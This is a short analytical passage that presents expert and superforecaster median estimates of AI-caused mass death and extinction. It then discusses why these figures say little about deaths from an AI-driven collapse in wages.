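| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
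| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Mass starvation after a collapse in wages might count towards the first row if it happened fast enough and people agreed that AI had caused it. But the medians do not separate starvation from engineered pandemics, wars or AI takeover. At today's population, the threshold is about 830 million deaths in five years, so even 50 million deaths a year would not reach it.

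The extinction estimates are even less useful for this purpose. They could be far too high because they include many causes of death unrelated to wages, or too low because economic exclusion might kill hundreds of millions of people in poor countries without causing extinction.
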